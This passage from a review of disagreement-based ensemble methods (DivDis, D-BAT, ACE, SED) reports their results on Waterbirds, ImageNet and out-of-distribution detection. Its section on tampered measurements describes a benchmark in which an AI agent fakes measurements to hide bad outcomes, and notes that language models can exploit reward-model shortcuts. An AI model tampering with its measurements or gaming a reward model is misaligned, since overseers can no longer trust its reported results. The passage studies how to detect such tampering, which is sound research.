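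In the original Waterbirds data, the background is an imperfect shortcut because 5% of the training birds have the wrong one. The table shows how well each method learned to recognise the bird with one head and the background with the other.

| Method | Bird, average | Bird, worst group | Background, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 51.1% | 63.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 33.1% | 68.7% |
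| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| ACE, limit 10% | 88.9% | 53.9% | 74.0% |
| ACE, limit 50% | 92.8% | 70.9% | 90.7% |

ACE's lead over DivDis in worst-group accuracy is smaller than the variation between DivDis's runs, so the two are about equal at recognising birds. ACE's clear advantage is that its other head learned the background. Lee and colleagues reported worst-group accuracy of 81% to 86% for DivDis on the same task, so results differ more between laboratories than between these methods.

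### Tampered measurements and reward models

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to language models, using a benchmark on tampered measurements. An AI agent acts, and several measurements indicate whether the outcome was good. In the trusted data the measurements are always accurate. In the untrusted data the agent sometimes tampers with them to hide a bad outcome, and about 10% of the positive results are fake. The rules "the outcome was good" and "the measurements are positive" therefore agree on all the trusted data.

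Agents in the benchmark never tamper when the outcome really is good, so the rules can disagree in only one way. Daniels and colleagues trained ACE for that pattern alone. This also solves the problem of choosing a head, since the correct head is the one that answers "bad" where the two disagree. The researchers measured how often a real success received a higher score than a fake one:

- A method that looks for measurements that contradict one another did best, with 0.985 on a task about a diamond in a vault and 0.961 on generated stories.
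- ACE came within 0.01 of it on the diamond task and was clearly better than two simple baselines on the stories.
- DivDis beat the baselines too, but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories.

ACE did not use the fact that there were several measurements, so it might still work against an agent that tampers with all of them and leaves no contradictions. The researchers did not test this. The models were small, with 350 million and one billion weights.

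Few other studies seem to have used this kind of disagreement training with language models. The obvious candidates are *reward models*, which score a language model's answers according to what people prefer. Developers use these scores to train the language model, so a reward model that has learned a shortcut, such as preferring long answers, passes it on to the language model. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that ensembles of reward models make training more robust but leave blind spots that the language model can exploit.

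In most of these ensembles, the models differ by chance. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models with the same starting network and preference data. The variance of their scores ranged from 3 to 14, and constant offsets between the models did not explain it. But ten models could vary this much and still all prefer long answers. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) builds varied reward models on purpose, but to represent the different views of the people who supplied the preferences, not to avoid shortcuts.

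### Errors in the labels

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all look for models that fit the training labels. Pagliardini and colleagues describe the aim as spreading the models out over all the rules that fit. If the labels contain a systematic error, the correct rule does not fit them, so every model learns the error, just as every programming team inherits a mistake in the specification.

Suppose that a plant's engineers recorded every overheating episode during maintenance as safe, which makes 5% of the labels wrong. A rule that copies this mistake fits the records perfectly. A model that follows the correct rule contradicts 5% of them, and its average error is at least:

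−0.95 × ln(0.95) − 0.05 × ln(0.05) = 0.20

D-BAT would favor the correct rule only if the weighted agreement penalty fell by more than 0.20. With a weight of 0.001, the average penalty would have to fall by more than 200, but a penalty of 5 already means that the chance of disagreement is below 1%. Random mistakes do less damage because they follow no pattern that a simple rule could copy.

Labelling some target inputs to choose between the heads may not help either. If the same engineers supply those labels, they will probably make the same mistake and choose the head that best reproduces it.

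The Waterbirds experiment by Daniels and colleagues indirectly tests how much harm label errors do. When a head learns the background, the bird labels are wrong for it on the 5% of photographs with mismatched backgrounds. When the researchers repeated the experiment with true background labels for that head, DivDis's accuracy on backgrounds rose from 72.9% to 92.4%, and D-BAT's accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%. A small share of labels that were all wrong in the same way may therefore have done a lot of harm. However, the new labels also specified which rules the heads should learn, so the gains do not measure the effect of the errors alone.

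Sometimes the people who label the data disagree about the correct label. According to *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026), whether training should then reward or discourage disagreement between models depends on how those people disagree.

### Disagreeing on hard training images

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, relaxed the rule that every model must fit every label. They wanted to train diverse ensembles on ImageNet, with its 1.28 million training images, where nobody has an obvious set of target inputs and comparing every pair of models is expensive. Their method, SED, makes the models disagree on the training images that the ensemble finds hard. It uses D-BAT's penalty and gives each image this weight:

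weight = ensemble's error on the image / (average error in the batch)²

If the average error is 0.5, an image with an error of 2 gets a weight of 8 and an image with an error of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.4. Early in training the average error is high, so all the weights are small and the models first learn to classify. SED applies the penalty to one random pair of models per batch and trains only the last two layers of a pretrained network, so the computation needed for the comparisons does not grow with the size of the ensemble.

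SED might let some models keep the right answer on wrongly labelled images, which are often hard. But it also pushes models away from correct labels on hard images, and the researchers did not separate the two effects.

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce target inputs instead of collecting them. They report results on par with methods that collect extra data.

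### Choosing a model, voting and raising a warning

A diverse ensemble can provide a better single model, a more accurate combined answer or a warning that an input is unfamiliar. Rubinstein and colleagues tested all three on ImageNet, and the results differed enough that success at one is a poor guide to success at the others.

The evidence for a better single model is strongest where researchers planted a perfect shortcut, as on Waterbirds. On ImageNet, SED's best model was only about as good as the best model from simpler ensembles. With five models, networks trained separately with varied settings did better than the methods designed for diversity. All these comparisons also make model selection easier than it is in practice, where an engineer with a few target labels will sometimes choose the wrong model. Rubinstein and colleagues picked the best model separately for each test set, Benoit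 and colleagues assumed a perfect choice, and Daniels and colleagues used test labels to match heads to rules.

Combining the models brought a clearer gain. On drawings and other renderings of ImageNet objects, a single network classified 44.7% of images correctly. Averaging the outputs of five SED models raised this to 48.7%, and averaging fifty raised it to 53.8%. Averaging the models' weights into one network, which takes less compute to run, gave 46.1% with five models and 46.5% with fifty. Abe and colleagues had found that rewarding diversity usually harms large networks. SED may have done better because it concentrates the disagreement on images that the ensemble gets wrong.

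Averaging can even produce a right answer from two wrong ones. Suppose that a picture shows a bear, and that two models give these probabilities:

| | Bear | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Averaging two models can give the correct answer, such as "bear", even when neither model chose it. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* reports many such corrections from averaging the weights of a pretrained network with those of a copy that has had further training. The effect needs at least three classes and models that make different mistakes, so two DivDis or D-BAT models on a two-class task cannot benefit from it.

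To detect unfamiliar images, Rubinstein and colleagues scored each image by taking the highest probability that any model gave to each class and averaging these over the classes. If every model is certain, the score is the number of different answers divided by the number of classes. They measured how often an unfamiliar image scored higher than an ordinary one, where 0.5 is guessing. The unfamiliar images were either artificially damaged ImageNet photographs or photographs of things outside ImageNet's categories.

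| Ensemble of five | Slight damage | Heavy damage | iNaturalist | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied training settings, ordinary confidence score | 0.642 | 0.861 | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| D-BAT's penalty, new score | 0.599 | 0.850 | 0.971 | 0.939 |
| SED, new score | 0.681 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.941 |

SED gave the best warnings in every column, but its best detectors classified images less accurately. The ensemble that best detected things outside ImageNet's categories classified 82.9% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 85.5% for the ensemble with varied settings. The ensemble that best detected damage classified only 1.0% correctly, because its five models gave five different answers to nearly every image. Engineers could use it as a separate alarm, but they would need another model to classify images.

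Disagreement can also warn of a problem with a whole batch of data. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains classifiers to fit the labelled data and contradict an existing model on new data, as D-BAT does, then uses them to test whether conditions have changed in a harmful way. Its loss moves probability away from the existing model's answer and spreads it evenly over the other classes. If the test raises an alarm, someone still has to find out what has changed and which answers are wrong.
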